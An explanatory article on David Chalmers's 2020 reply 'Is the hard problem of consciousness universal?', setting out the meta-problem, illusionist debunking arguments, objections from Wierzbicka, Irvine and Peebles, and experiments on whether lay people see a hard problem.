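# Chalmers's "Is the Hard Problem of Consciousness Universal?" and the Meta-Problem

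## The meta-problem and the debate that led to the 2020 article

The meta-problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why people think that consciousness is hard to explain. The philosopher David Chalmers (2018) set it out as a research programme for philosophers and scientists in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, which drew 39 commentaries. His *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020) is the second of three articles replying to them. It concerns whether people in general sense that consciousness is hard to explain, or only some cultures and some philosophers do.

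The debate concerns phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. Most people think that humans who are awake are conscious, many think that cats and bats are, and few think that trees or rocks are. Similarly, a mental state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Seeing a bright red square and feeling pain are conscious states, but a background belief that Paris is in France is not conscious while the person is thinking about something else.

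The hard problem is the problem of explaining how and why physical processes give rise to phenomenal consciousness. Chalmers named it in 1995 in "Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness", according to his annotated list of *papers on consciousness*. He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining learning, memory, perceptual integration and verbal report. Many of the easy problems remain unsolved, but each concerns a function, something that a system does, and scientists know in principle how to explain a function by finding the neural or computational mechanism that performs it. Chalmers argues that this method doesn't explain experience, because someone who had explained every function of the brain could still ask why those functions come with experience.

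The meta-problem is one of the easy problems. Chalmers uses the term "problem reports" for statements that consciousness is specially puzzling, such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". Making a statement is behaviour, so if all human behaviour has a physical or functional explanation, problem reports do too. Chalmers still expects the answer to bear on the hard problem, because the mechanisms that generate reports about consciousness are presumably closely tied to consciousness itself. Some hold that solving the meta-problem would dissolve the hard problem. A more cautious view is that it would only limit the forms a solution to the hard problem could take.

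The idea of the meta-problem predates the term. As a graduate student at Indiana, Chalmers wrote, but never tried to publish, a paper about the odd fact that our claims about consciousness should have a reductive explanation even if consciousness has none. Materialists had long tried to explain away the intuition that the mind is non-physical. In 1956, for instance, U. T. Place attributed it to a "phenomenological fallacy," the mistake of thinking that people who describe how things look to them are describing objects on a kind of internal cinema screen.

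### Problem intuitions

Reports are only the surface of what needs explaining. Chalmers therefore concentrates on problem intuitions, which are dispositions to make problem reports or the judgments they express. He counts judgments that people reach by philosophical argument, but he gives most weight to those that come before any argument. Four classes are central:

- Explanatory intuitions: consciousness is hard to explain. A person might grant that science can trace every nerve signal in a toothache and still feel that this leaves out why it hurts.
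- Metaphysical intuitions: consciousness is non-physical, or somehow fundamental. "My feelings can't just be brain cells firing" is an everyday version.
- Knowledge intuitions: experience gives a special kind of knowledge from the inside, and other minds are correspondingly hard to know. People say that nobody who has not given birth knows what it is like.
- Modal intuitions: experience could have been different, or absent, with everything physical the same. Many people have wondered whether someone else sees red where they see green.

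Of the four classes of intuition, Chalmers treats the explanatory and metaphysical ones as the core. There are also related intuitions outside these classes, including the intuition that consciousness makes life worth living and the common intuition that robots are not conscious.

Two thought experiments recur throughout the literature. Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has read everything there is to know about the physics, biology and neuroscience of colour (retold in Edmonds, *Thought experiment 9*, 2025). The knowledge intuition is that she will still learn something when she first sees red. Jackson's *Mind and Illusion* (2003) explains why this is odd. Hearing how heat speeds up water molecules until they escape teaches someone about boiling, but no amount of physical information seems to teach anyone what it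 is like to see red. A philosophical zombie is a physical or functional duplicate of a person that has no consciousness. The modal intuition is that zombies might be possible, or at least conceivable.

People can have an intuition without endorsing it. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 36% judged zombies conceivable but not metaphysically possible. A physicalist may share the intuition behind the zombie case but think that other reasons outweigh it. Solving the meta-problem still requires explaining why they have that intuition.

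### Explaining the intuitions without mentioning consciousness

Chalmers asks for a topic-neutral explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling, one in physical, computational, evolutionary or other terms that do not mention consciousness. For his purposes, he sets aside the answer that people find it puzzling because it is puzzling and they have noticed. That answer assumes realism from the start, and it turns the easy problem back into a hard one, since explaining the intuitions would require explaining consciousness. The intuitions also need restating in topic-neutral terms. The judgment to explain becomes something like "we have special properties that are hard to explain in physical terms", which even a zombie might make.

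A topic-neutral explanation still allows consciousness to play a causal role. A programmer can explain a person's behaviour computationally without mentioning neurons, even though neurons produce that behaviour. Chalmers argues that consciousness might likewise carry out the processes that a topic-neutral explanation describes only in outline.

One of the candidates Chalmers finds promising owes much to the philosopher Derk Pereboom. Chalmers had argued in 1987 that almost any intelligent machine would be puzzled about consciousness, and he approaches this candidate by imagining how one might design a robot. A robot that perceives and acts will do better if it tracks its own states as well as the world. For example, it might track that it is seeing something or that it has judged itself to be in danger. To do this, it needs a self-model, an internal representation of its states and processes.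 The self-model must represent which states are similar, but it has no access to the underlying mechanisms. An efficient design marks each state with a simple quality, using the same quality for similar states.

Colour vision plausibly works this way. Surfaces reflect light in complicated patterns, and a visual system can encode them on three axes (red to green, blue to yellow, dark to bright) that it keeps separate from its representation of space. Colours then look like simple qualities that objects have in addition to their physical properties. If introspection uses a similar code, the qualities in the self-model will be unconnected with anything the system represents as physical, so they will seem irreducible too. If asked why it says that a green object is present, the robot can answer that it is representing a green object. If asked why it says it is representing one, it can give no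 further reason, because its self-model includes nothing about how the state arose. It will therefore treat the state as something it knows directly. This explains, without mentioning consciousness, why the robot judges that it has direct knowledge of simple, non-physical qualities.

The step to "non-physical" is the weakest. A system can fail to represent a state as physical without representing it as non-physical. In 1968 David Armstrong, an Australian materialist, compared the step to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and the audience sees her as headless. Chalmers answers that people often see a body whose head is out of view without seeing it as headless, so the illusion itself needs explaining. Belief raises a similar difficulty. The processes behind a belief are just as hidden from introspection, and people also know their beliefs without inference, yet hardly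 anyone finds the belief that Canberra is in Australia mysterious the way pain is.

As a repair, Chalmers tentatively proposes that people have a sense of being directly acquainted with their experiences and with the qualities those experiences present, but have no such sense about their beliefs. This identifies the difference but does not yet explain it, and he concedes that his account is in some respects closer to a fuller statement of what needs explaining than to an explanation. The search for other mechanisms continues. In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) trace the puzzle to an inflated expectation that another person, or we ourselves, could understand us perfectly.

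### Debunking, illusionism and the realist's answer

Suppose that some explanation of this kind succeeds. Illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist but seems to because introspection misleads us, can then put it to work in a debunking argument. Chalmers formulates the argument as follows:

1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
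2. If so, those beliefs are unjustified.
3. Therefore our beliefs about consciousness are unjustified.

Critics of religion reason similarly when they explain belief in gods without supposing that any gods exist. If the explanation would hold whether or not the belief were true, the belief could be true only by luck. This conclusion does not establish illusionism, because an unjustified belief may still be correct, but illusionism is a natural next step. In a commentary quoted in Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher Keith Frankish asked what could justify continued confidence in consciousness once every intuition about it has been explained away.

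Chalmers, a realist about phenomenal consciousness, offers several ways to block the argument. A topic-neutral explanation covers the intuitions in their restated form, but he holds that a full belief about one's own experience is partly made up of that experience. If so, no explanation of the belief is independent of consciousness. He also holds that such beliefs are justified by acquaintance with the experience itself, not by their causes.

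His remaining reply is that an explanation can leave out consciousness without being "independent" of it. A physicist could explain someone's belief in a table without mentioning tables, and this would not undermine the belief, provided that the particles in the explanation make up the table. Similarly, an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness does not undermine belief in it if consciousness in fact causes the intuitions or carries out the processes behind them. The argument succeeds only if consciousness plays no part in those processes, and a solution to the meta-problem does not establish that.

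Chalmers admits that some discomfort remains, because if the structure of the brain's processing is enough to explain why people say what they say about consciousness, it looks like a fortunate coincidence that what they say is true. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, questions Chalmers's formulation of this problem and develops another. The coincidence worry seems the harder of the two to answer, since a realist cannot answer it by appealing to acquaintance. The realist would have to explain why consciousness and the processes behind the reports go together, and Chalmers grants that nobody has such an explanation.

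Chalmers also argues that illusionism itself is false because people sometimes feel pain, and if illusionism were true, nobody would. An illusionist might reply that pain exists and deny only that it is non-physical or indescribable. Chalmers answers that the hard problem doesn't depend on pain having either property, because it arises as soon as there is something it is like to be in pain. Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that realists cannot support the premise about pain in the way their argument requires. Duncan (2023), in *How You Know You're Conscious*, defends realism, arguing that we can know consciousness exists even if the debunking arguments are sound.

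Realists also face the meta-problem challenge. Anyone who proposes a mechanism as the basis of consciousness should explain how it helps to produce our reports of consciousness, since it would be strange if the two had little to do with each other. This is difficult for integrated information theory, which identifies the basis of consciousness with a measure of how far a system integrates information. The theory implies that a system with a high score could have a simulated counterpart that scores zero and makes the same reports, which suggests that the integration does not explain them.

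Global workspace theory holds that consciousness depends on information becoming available throughout the brain. It does somewhat better, because people can report only what is available for report, but it does not explain why they report being puzzled. The challenge gives a reason to doubt both theories but does not refute either. Kirkeby-Hinrup's *Two Caveats to the Meta-Problem Challenge* (2020) also disputes how much the challenge should count, arguing that problem intuitions deserve no special status in explaining the hard problem.

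### The symposium and the three replies

François Kammerer, a philosopher who works on illusionism, edited the symposium for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the 2018 article. The call for papers, posted on The Brains Blog, invited contributions of up to 4,000 words from every field of consciousness studies, with a deadline of 31 January 2019. The commentaries appeared in 2019 and 2020. According to Chalmers, about half discussed solutions to the meta-problem, about a quarter asked whether the intuitions are universal, widespread or culturally local, and about a quarter dealt with illusionism and debunking.

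Chalmers answered each group in a separate article, and all three articles came out in the 2020 issue with the last 17 commentaries. *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?* (Chalmers, 2020) answers those who proposed or criticised solutions, including Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson, who argue that the brain represents some of its own intermediate conclusions as especially certain and then finds them irreducibly special. *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (Chalmers, 2020) deals with the arguments of the previous section. The reply on universality comes between them and, at 31 pages, is the longest of the three.

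The 2020 article examines an assumption that Chalmers had made almost in passing in 2018, that the intuitions behind the hard problem are "widely shared, or at least that they have a widely shared basis". He said then that the assumption was open to empirical refutation and that he would be delighted to see cross-cultural, developmental and historical research testing it. He conceded that the intuitions are not universal among people who have thought about the matter. He also anticipated the objection that he was describing the intuitions of philosophers, "and of a subclass of philosophers at that".

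Several commentators pressed that charge. Chalmers had said that a full solution must explain why the intuitions are not universal, if they are not. Irvine held him to this requirement in a 2019 commentary and stressed how much empirical work was still needed to find out which intuitions, if any, are universal. Díaz later reported experiments, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, that added to the doubt about universality.

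The solutions Chalmers favours depend on how widespread the intuitions are. Nearly everyone presumably has a self-model that marks its states with simple qualities, so this self-model is a good candidate for the source of the intuitions if nearly everyone has those too. If only some people have them, the self-model cannot be the whole explanation, and language, schooling or the influence of Descartes, which Chalmers had treated as secondary in 2018, might explain the rest. He had noted then that the intuitions would be worth explaining even if only some people had them, but an explanation that predicts the same puzzlement in everyone would still be wrong. Chalmers therefore had to show that the intuitions are widespread, or rely on the second half of his assumption, that people share the basis of the intuitions even where they do not share the intuitions themselves.

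## What it would mean for the problem to be universal

Problem intuitions could be universal (everyone has them), widespread (most people do) or culturally local (people have them in some cultures but not in others, perhaps because of a language, a religion or a philosophical tradition). An intuition can also be rare without being local. If one person in five had problem intuitions in every society, we would have to explain why some people have them and others don't by differences between individuals rather than between traditions.

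Chalmers's working assumption requires only that the intuitions be widely shared or have a widely shared basis. The strength of this assumption depends on what counts as having an intuition. Because Chalmers treats problem intuitions as dispositions, a person can have one without making the corresponding judgment, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

### Judgments, dispositions and a shared basis

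A neuroscientist who is a convinced physicalist might deny that zombies are possible, yet find it easy to imagine one and have to remind herself why she thinks the case is impossible. She is a counterexample to universality if it requires everyone to judge that consciousness is something over and above the physical, but not if it requires only a disposition to judge this, because she has the disposition and her other beliefs override it. In 2018 Chalmers allowed for such intuitions, describing them as "psychologically outweighed by other forces".

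A direct question can also fail to reveal the intuition in someone who endorses it. In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers (2022) says that if asked whether a duplicate of him would be conscious, he would answer "yes, of course", because it would be conscious in any possible situation close to the actual one. He still thinks that a duplicate without consciousness is conceivable, and the first step of the zombie argument requires only that.

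The appeal to dispositions makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test, because a defender could explain away any denial by saying that the person has the intuition but something else outweighs it. So there has to be some other sign of the disposition. The neuroscientist shows one when she reports finding the zombie case tempting and feels that she must argue against it, but someone who understands the case and isn't tempted by it doesn't.

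A disposition to make problem reports also needs conditions under which it shows itself, since few people make them unprompted. People might make them in response to a survey, after ten minutes of thought, or after a term of philosophy. The more prompting a defender of universality allows, the more people will count as having the intuition. Sękowski and Rorot (2021), in *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, give examples from people with no training in philosophy, one of whom accepted an account of what the brain does and then asked, "but how do I experience X?" The remark sounds like the hard problem, but one of the two philosophers had prompted it in private conversation, so it is better evidence that people can reach the problem with help than that many would reach it alone.

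The claim that there is a shared basis is weaker still. Someone might have a self-model that marks pain with a simple quality, yet have no disposition to find pain puzzling because they have never compared how pain seems with what science has found out about the brain. The basis would then be universal even though the intuition was not. Since all human beliefs have a shared basis in the human brain in a loose sense, an informative version of this claim has to identify something that bears specifically on consciousness and explain why it leads to puzzlement in only some people.

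### Wierzbicka's objection from translation

Testing any of these claims across cultures requires words that people in those cultures can understand. In *From ‘Consciousness’ to ‘I Think, I Feel, I Know’*, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka (2019) argues that Chalmers ignores this requirement. She considers "consciousness" and "experience" untranslatable English words, products of one history and culture. She argues that valid claims about human beings in general should instead use words that all languages share, such as "think", "feel" and "know".

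The objection comes from a long research programme that compares the vocabularies of many languages to find concepts common to all of them. *On folk conceptions of mind* (Wierzbicka, 2006) reports about sixty, among them people, body, part, think, know, feel, good and bad. Her retrospective *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later* gives the number as 65. She had already objected in 2006 to comparing cultures through the English word "mind", because this treats one culture's concept as a neutral standard. The same worry applies to "consciousness", because a researcher who asks whether the speakers of some language find consciousness puzzling has assumed that they group seeing, hurting and feeling sad together as English-speaking philosophers do.

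Chalmers can reply that he defines the intuitions by the judgments people are disposed to make, whatever words they use. Speakers of a language with no general term for consciousness may still have concepts of pain or of seeing red, and the problem can arise for one such state at a time. Someone who wonders how skin damage could ever produce pain has an explanatory intuition about pain, even without a concept that also covers colour and sadness. Likewise, the neuroscientist could give up the word "consciousness" and still be inclined to think that a duplicate of a person could scream when burned without feeling pain.

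Some problem intuitions can be expressed in words close to those Wierzbicka recommends. "People can know many things about my body and not know what I feel" is close to the knowledge intuition, and "what I feel is not part of my body" is a crude version of the metaphysical one. The explanatory intuition is harder to translate, because it contrasts experience with physical processes in general, and "body" is a much narrower notion than "physical". Chalmers's "something it is like" is also an English phrase that philosophers use in a special sense. Still, the first two examples suggest that the problem does not depend on the word "consciousness". Much of Wierzbicka's objection remains, however, because speakers of another language could understand these sentences without being inclined to agree with them.

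### Irvine's objection from variation

People who share a language may still differ in their intuitions about consciousness. In *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine (2019) questions the "we" in Chalmers's phrase "why we think that there is a problem of consciousness". Irvine, who doubts that there is a genuine hard problem, suggests that some people may have only a few of the problem intuitions and others none. She adds that there is very little evidence either way, which is a reason to take this possibility as seriously as its opposite.

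People may also have the intuitions but give them different weight. Everyone has intuitions that they drop as soon as they remember something they know, and nobody builds a philosophical problem on those. Explaining where problem intuitions come from would therefore not explain why philosophers and scientists treat consciousness as a serious problem. Irvine mentions several possible reasons for the difference, including that the intuitions are more vivid in some people or that some people trust intuition more in all their philosophical reasoning. Psychologists have studied intuition in decision-making, but mostly through general mechanisms such as association and familiarity. It is unclear how far their findings apply if, as Chalmers proposes, intuitions about consciousness come from a specific structure in perception and introspection.

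Chalmers already thought in 2018 that other forces can outweigh an intuition, so the same intuition can carry different weight with different people. The physicalist neuroscientist and a dualist colleague may share the intuition and differ only in their other beliefs. But this doesn't help with someone who lacks the intuition, for whom Chalmers has to fall back on the shared basis. Nor does it explain why the same scientific evidence outweighs the intuition in one person and not in another. Irvine thinks realists should explain why people with accurate intuitions become illusionists, and illusionists should explain why some people find a mistaken intuition so important.

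### Peebles's objection from inference

In *Two Problems for Non-Inferentialist Views of the Meta-Problem*, Graham Peebles (2020) disputes Chalmers's account of how people arrive at the hard problem. On that account, as Peebles describes it, judgments about the problem arise from introspection without inference. Peebles objects that this does not seem to fit the psychological facts about how people come to realise that there is a hard problem. He also objects that formulations of the problem contain more than introspection presents. Introspection may present a pain as sharp and unpleasant, for example, but "no physical process explains this pain" also involves the ideas of a physical process and of explanation, and it is unclear how introspection could supply those. Both difficulties disappear if people instead infer that there is a hard problem, because the other premises of the inference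 can supply the missing ideas.

In a commentary excerpted by Closer to Truth, Galen Strawson, who believes that consciousness is wholly physical, argues that almost everyone who thinks it cannot be physical overestimates how much they know about the physical. If he is right, the metaphysical intuition rests partly on a picture of matter, and it could vary because people in other times and places have pictured matter differently. Someone who had never thought of matter as lacking feeling would have less reason to be surprised that a body feels.

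Chalmers can reply that the meta-problem includes these judgments however people reach them. His definition doesn't require problem intuitions to be immediate, and in 2018 he counted judgments that people reach by argument. If Peebles is right about the inference, he has proposed a different solution to the meta-problem but hasn't eliminated it. On a mixed account, the self-model could make people feel that they know simple qualities directly, and reasoning about the brain could then lead them to conclude that no physical process explains those qualities. For example, the neuroscientist may have learned about zombies from a book and found the case immediately compelling because of how her own pains seem to her.

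The mixed account is perhaps the most plausible way to understand a "widely shared basis", but it has a drawback for Chalmers, who gave most weight to intuitions that come before argument. On this account, a sense of direct acquaintance with pain or colour comes before argument, but the thought that this poses a problem for science comes later, in people who have the relevant ideas about science.

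### Consequences if the intuitions are not universal

An explanation of the intuitions would then have to cover three groups: people who have them and take them seriously, people who have them and set them aside, and people who don't have them. Irvine argues that this is hardest for accounts that appeal to mental machinery common to all humans. Chalmers often criticises solutions for failing to show that the intuitions are inevitable, but the more inevitable an account implies they are, the harder it is to explain why some people lack them. A defender could suggest that people without the intuitions introspect differently and have more access to the underlying mechanisms, but Irvine finds this unlikely and somewhat ad hoc.

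Irvine looks for the difference in "shallower" factors, such as styles of thinking, entrenched values, academic commitments and biases in how people select and weigh information. Kammerer objected that if the causes are shallow, people should gain and lose the intuitions easily over a lifetime, but some people keep them no matter how many illusionist arguments they meet. Irvine answers that by "shallow" she means only that the factor varies across a population. Such a factor can still be very stable within one person, as a first language is.

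Variation in whether people find consciousness puzzling is a problem for accounts based on shared introspective mechanisms only if they treat the mechanism as sufficient. If the self-model is necessary for the puzzlement but produces it only together with certain concepts or background beliefs, we should expect some variation. A much harder case for the account would be people who understand the question and share the relevant beliefs about the brain but still don't find consciousness puzzling. Other explanations allow for variation more naturally. Fernando and colleagues trace the puzzle to an inflated expectation of being perfectly understood, and people could plausibly differ in how strongly they expect that.

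Realists face an additional difficulty. Chalmers thinks a realist should expect the nature of consciousness, or of its basis, to explain our judgments about consciousness. The connection would be closest if consciousness itself carried out part of the process that generates the intuitions. But then every conscious person would have some of the machinery for being puzzled, and it would be harder to explain why some people aren't puzzled. A realist can loosen the connection by giving a larger role to education or style of thinking. This makes the variation easy to explain, but consciousness then explains less of what people say about it. Irvine concludes that illusionists have the easier task because they have no such connection to preserve. She calls the argument "very far from a knock-down" and grants that consciousness could be a main cause of the intuitions without being enough to produce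 them.

Some realists may accept a loose connection between consciousness and what people think about it. *Two Caveats to the Meta-Problem Challenge* describes the possibility that the mechanism that makes a mental content conscious does not depend on what that content is. The mechanism would then have no systematic connection with people's views about consciousness, so it would not be surprising if some conscious people saw no problem. A realist who accepts this can no longer fault a theory of consciousness for failing to explain problem reports.

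Irvine's comparison may also understate the difficulty for illusionists. Sękowski and Rorot liken the illusionist's view of experience to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations because the brain switches interpretations. That illusion comes from ordinary visual processing, so we would expect nearly everyone to see it. An illusionist who thinks that introspection misleads people in the same built-in way must also explain why some people are not misled. The difficulty is smaller for an illusionist who traces the intuitions to a philosophical mistake, because such mistakes spread through teaching and argument.

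Even universal intuitions would not show that realism is true. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”—it’s human psychology that makes it so!*, links the intuitions to psychological biases and concludes that they cannot be trusted to reflect what consciousness is. A bias shared by all humans could give them all the same wrong idea. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, argues more generally that each of the main positions on the hard problem can account for problem reports, and that we cannot tell which account is correct. The same may well be true of accounts of why only some people make these reports.

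In *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses* (2022), Eyyuphan Ozdemir draws a much stronger conclusion from non-universality. He considers two claims, that phenomenal consciousness exists and that it creates a gap in physical explanation. He argues that philosophers defend them mainly by appealing to intuitions they take to be natural and therefore widespread. If most people lack those intuitions, the usual defence fails. Realists must then explain why anyone should believe that phenomenal consciousness exists when so few people find it intuitive, a challenge he calls the "reverse meta-problem".

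The challenge bears more directly on the claim about a gap than on the claim about existence. A person may be certain that a burn hurts and never suspect that this is difficult to explain. Chalmers also holds that acquaintance justifies his belief in consciousness. If it does, his own pain would be enough to justify the belief even if nobody else shared his puzzlement. But if other people are just as directly acquainted with their pains, a realist still has to explain why some of them see nothing special to explain.

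## Experiments on whether ordinary people see a hard problem

Few people outside philosophy have heard the phrase "phenomenal consciousness", so experimenters can't ask them directly whether it poses a hard problem. Most experimenters have instead asked which mental states people attribute to robots, companies and other unusual entities. If people group seeing and feeling pain together as conscious states, as philosophers do, they should presumably give the same answer when asked whether a robot can see and whether it can feel pain.

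### The robot that sees red but feels no pain

Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, compared philosophers with lay people, meaning people with little or no training in philosophy or consciousness studies. Participants read a short story about either a normal human or a simple robot that didn't look human. In one version the human or robot had to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door, and did so. In another the red box gave an electric shock, and the human or robot did not try to move it again. Participants then said whether the human or robot saw red, or felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), with 4 for "not sure". Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, gives the average answers:

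| | Human sees red | Human feels pain | Robot sees red | Robot feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |
| Lay people | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |

All eight averages differed significantly from the midpoint. Lay people accepted that the robot saw red but denied that it felt pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. However, the philosophers' average for the robot seeing red was only half a point below "not sure", and their answers varied widely.

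Sytsma and Machery reasoned that if everyone's own experience makes phenomenal consciousness obvious, lay people should classify seeing red and feeling pain together, since both are standard examples of it. Lay people did not, so they apparently lack the philosophers' concept. Sytsma and Machery first suggested that people distinguish states that feel pleasant or unpleasant, such as pain, from states that feel neither, such as seeing red. Sytsma later dropped this explanation and proposed that people hold a "naive" view, on which colours are in objects and pains are in body parts even when nobody sees the colour or feels the pain.

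The pattern has held up. A project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy found it again. The philosopher Brian Talbot objected that only people's reflective answers count, not their quick reactions. Sytsma recounts in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that he and Machery responded with three more studies. The first measured how readily participants override a first impulse, the second used the same test beforehand to make people more reflective, and the third printed the story in a form that was hard to read, so that people had to read it with effort. Most participants still said that the robot saw the colour of the box, and in the first study their answers did not correlate with their reflection scores.

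It is less clear what we can infer from the pattern about people's concepts. The philosophers Fiala, Arico and Nichols say it is a platitude in our culture that robots cannot feel pain or emotion. Someone who has absorbed this platitude will deny that the robot felt pain, whether or not they have a general concept of consciousness.

In their commentary *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) use the robot study to challenge the "we" in Chalmers's question of why we think there is a problem of consciousness. They argue that people must recognise the phenomenal side of experience before they can find it puzzling, and that most people don't recognise it. To test this, they ran a new cross-cultural study that added questions about whether the human or robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". Philosophers often use "experience" for phenomenal consciousness, so the new wording should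 have made the intended meaning clearer. But people still tended to say that the robot experienced red but not pain.

An early version of the paper was subtitled "Evidence that Problem Intuitions Are Not Widespread". The published subtitle replaces "Problem Intuitions" with the concept of phenomenal consciousness, which is closer to what the experiment tested, because asking people whether a robot experiences red does not show whether they find experience hard to explain.

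### Chalmers's reply: two readings of mental words

Chalmers had already answered the original robot study in a footnote to his 2018 article, where he says that ordinary mental words have both a functional and a phenomenal reading. To see red in the functional sense is to pick out red things and act accordingly, while to see red in the phenomenal sense is to have an experience with a certain character. People say that an automatic door "sees" them coming without meaning that the door has experiences, but they rarely say that a car feels pain when someone dents it. Chalmers had written in 1996 that words for sensations, such as "pain", suggest the phenomenal reading more strongly than words for perception, such as "see", so he regards the robot result as one he had predicted.

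In the footnote, Chalmers also denies that problem intuitions require a general concept of consciousness. He thinks that many or most people have concepts of specific experiences, such as feeling pain or experiencing a colour, and he is neutral on whether they also have a general concept that unites these. Someone who wonders whether another person's green looks like her red needs only concepts of specific colour experiences.

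In the 2020 article, Chalmers applied both points to Sytsma and Ozdemir. According to Wyrwa, he argued that even if their results show that people have no single concept of phenomenal consciousness, people may still have several separate phenomenal concepts. He also held that even "experiencing red" is less likely than "feeling pain" to call up a phenomenal concept. This is plausible up to a point, because "experience" has ordinary uses that imply no feeling, as when a bridge experiences high winds. He also stated the universality claim more cautiously. Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, quotes him as attributing the tendency to make problem reports to "a good majority of people", at least among reflective people in contemporary Western cultures.

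A reply like this risks making the claim irrefutable, because a defender can say that people read a word functionally whenever they attribute the state to a robot and phenomenally whenever they refuse to. But Chalmers had said in advance which words would favour which reading, and he would have been wrong if lay people had said that the robot felt pain but did not see red. The extension to "experiencing red" is less convincing, because it came after the result and concerns a word that philosophers rely on to convey the phenomenal reading. Its defenders should say what wording would convey that reading to lay people, and what answers would then count against universality.

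Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that participants had said the robot saw red because the question gave them no other way to say that it had processed the colour. To test this, they let people tick any statements that seemed right, including that the robot had "detected green", "saw green" or "identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 people (28%) ticked "saw green" for the robot, against 16 of 28 (57%) for a human. Yet only half ticked "detected green" for the human, who had plainly done so, which suggests that the format also discouraged correct answers.

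Sytsma repeated the test with a blue box and 90 people, who each read about either the robot or the human. Of those who read about the robot, 42% said it saw blue. He then reworded the options so that they all mentioned the box and gave them to 100 people, again divided between the two stories. Slightly more than half of those who read about the robot said it saw the box. This makes it less likely that people chose "saw" only for lack of a better word. The functional reading remains possible, because someone can tick both "saw" and "detected" and mean the same thing by them. Sytsma thinks people tend to treat the two words as synonyms in this setting. He and Chalmers could therefore agree about what participants meant by "see" but disagree about whether the same people also have a concept of what seeing is like.

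Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, taught participants the distinction first, telling them that "experiencers" have an inner life and that thermostats and burglar alarms do not. He concluded that ordinary people have a conception of the qualities of experience but regard those qualities as physical. If so, people can have phenomenal concepts without the intuition that experience is non-physical. Sytsma objected that such a study measures how people use a concept they have just learned, not how they thought beforehand.

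The part of Chalmers's reply about specific concepts is easier to test. If "pain" readily suggests the phenomenal reading, and a concept of pain is enough to produce problem intuitions, many people should find it hard to see how brain activity could explain pain. Experimenters can ask people about this directly instead of asking about a robot.

### Asking what science can explain

The psychologists Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) asked people whether science could one day fully explain various phenomena. The more closely people associated a phenomenon with subjective experience, the less they expected science to explain it fully. The same was true of phenomena to which a person has privileged access, meaning that others can't observe them in the same way. Chalmers cited this work in 2018 as one of the few studies of explanatory intuitions.

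Sytsma and Ozdemir objected that the average answer for the vast majority of items was above the midpoint, on the side of science succeeding. This shows that participants did not generally regard experience as beyond science. They may still have found it especially hard to explain, since people can expect science to solve a problem they consider exceptionally difficult. The study therefore supports a difference of degree, whereas the hard problem is supposed to involve a difference in kind.

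Díaz asked about that difference more directly. He chose pain because earlier work suggested it was the state most likely to prompt problem intuitions, and he recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first study, 58 people read that a certain kind of activity in the insula, a brain region, accompanies every pain and determines whether it throbs or stabs. They also read that water consists of H2O. On a scale from 1 to 6, they then rated whether the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and whether the feeling of pain "is just" that activity, and answered matching questions about water.

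The participants saw hardly any difference between pain and water, though philosophers have often used this comparison to bring out what is special about pain. Average agreement that the science fully explains the phenomenon was 4.38 for both. Average agreement that the phenomenon "is just" the physical thing was 4.33 for pain and 4.59 for water, which is not a significant difference. About 80% agreed with each claim about pain.

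The text about the insula might have pushed people towards agreement, so Díaz gave 64 other participants all of it, part of it or none. The amount of information had no significant effect, and 81% and 77% agreed with the two claims about pain. But this time agreement was significantly higher for water. As in Gottlieb and Lombrozo's study, experience seemed somewhat harder to reduce than other things, though most people still accepted the reduction.

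The wording mattered more when Díaz tried to prompt the intuitions. He told 60 people that pain is subjective and brain activity is objective, and that it remains controversial whether they are the same thing. Agreement fell to 47% for the claim about explanation and 57% for the claim about identity. Of the 26 people who denied that pain is just neural activity, 15 gave reasons that at least one coder classed as problem intuitions, such as that pain is "more than just neural activity". Coders also classed 15 answers as doubts about the state of the science, and four answers were in both groups. The coders often disagreed, so these counts are rough.

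The last study, with 119 people, also included statements that there is a gap between pain and the brain. On a combined score, 41% of people showed problem intuitions, 48% showed the opposite and 11% were in the middle. People who thought the research described was good or fairly complete were less likely to have the intuitions. Scores on a test of reflection and a questionnaire about attention to one's feelings did not predict them. Díaz concludes that people think good science is difficult, not that consciousness poses a hard problem, and that this suggests there is no hard problem.

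The conclusion about the hard problem goes well beyond the data. People may have rated the research poorly because they already doubted that brain activity could be pain. Díaz considers this possibility and argues that attention to one's feelings, which he uses to measure acquaintance with experience, does not explain the link. But the questionnaire contained statements such as "I can feel close to someone, even in moments of silence", and people can be fully aware of their toothaches without being interested in examining their emotions. The reflection test used trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Someone who answers these correctly may never have thought about the mind, so the result is weak evidence about Chalmers's "reflective people".

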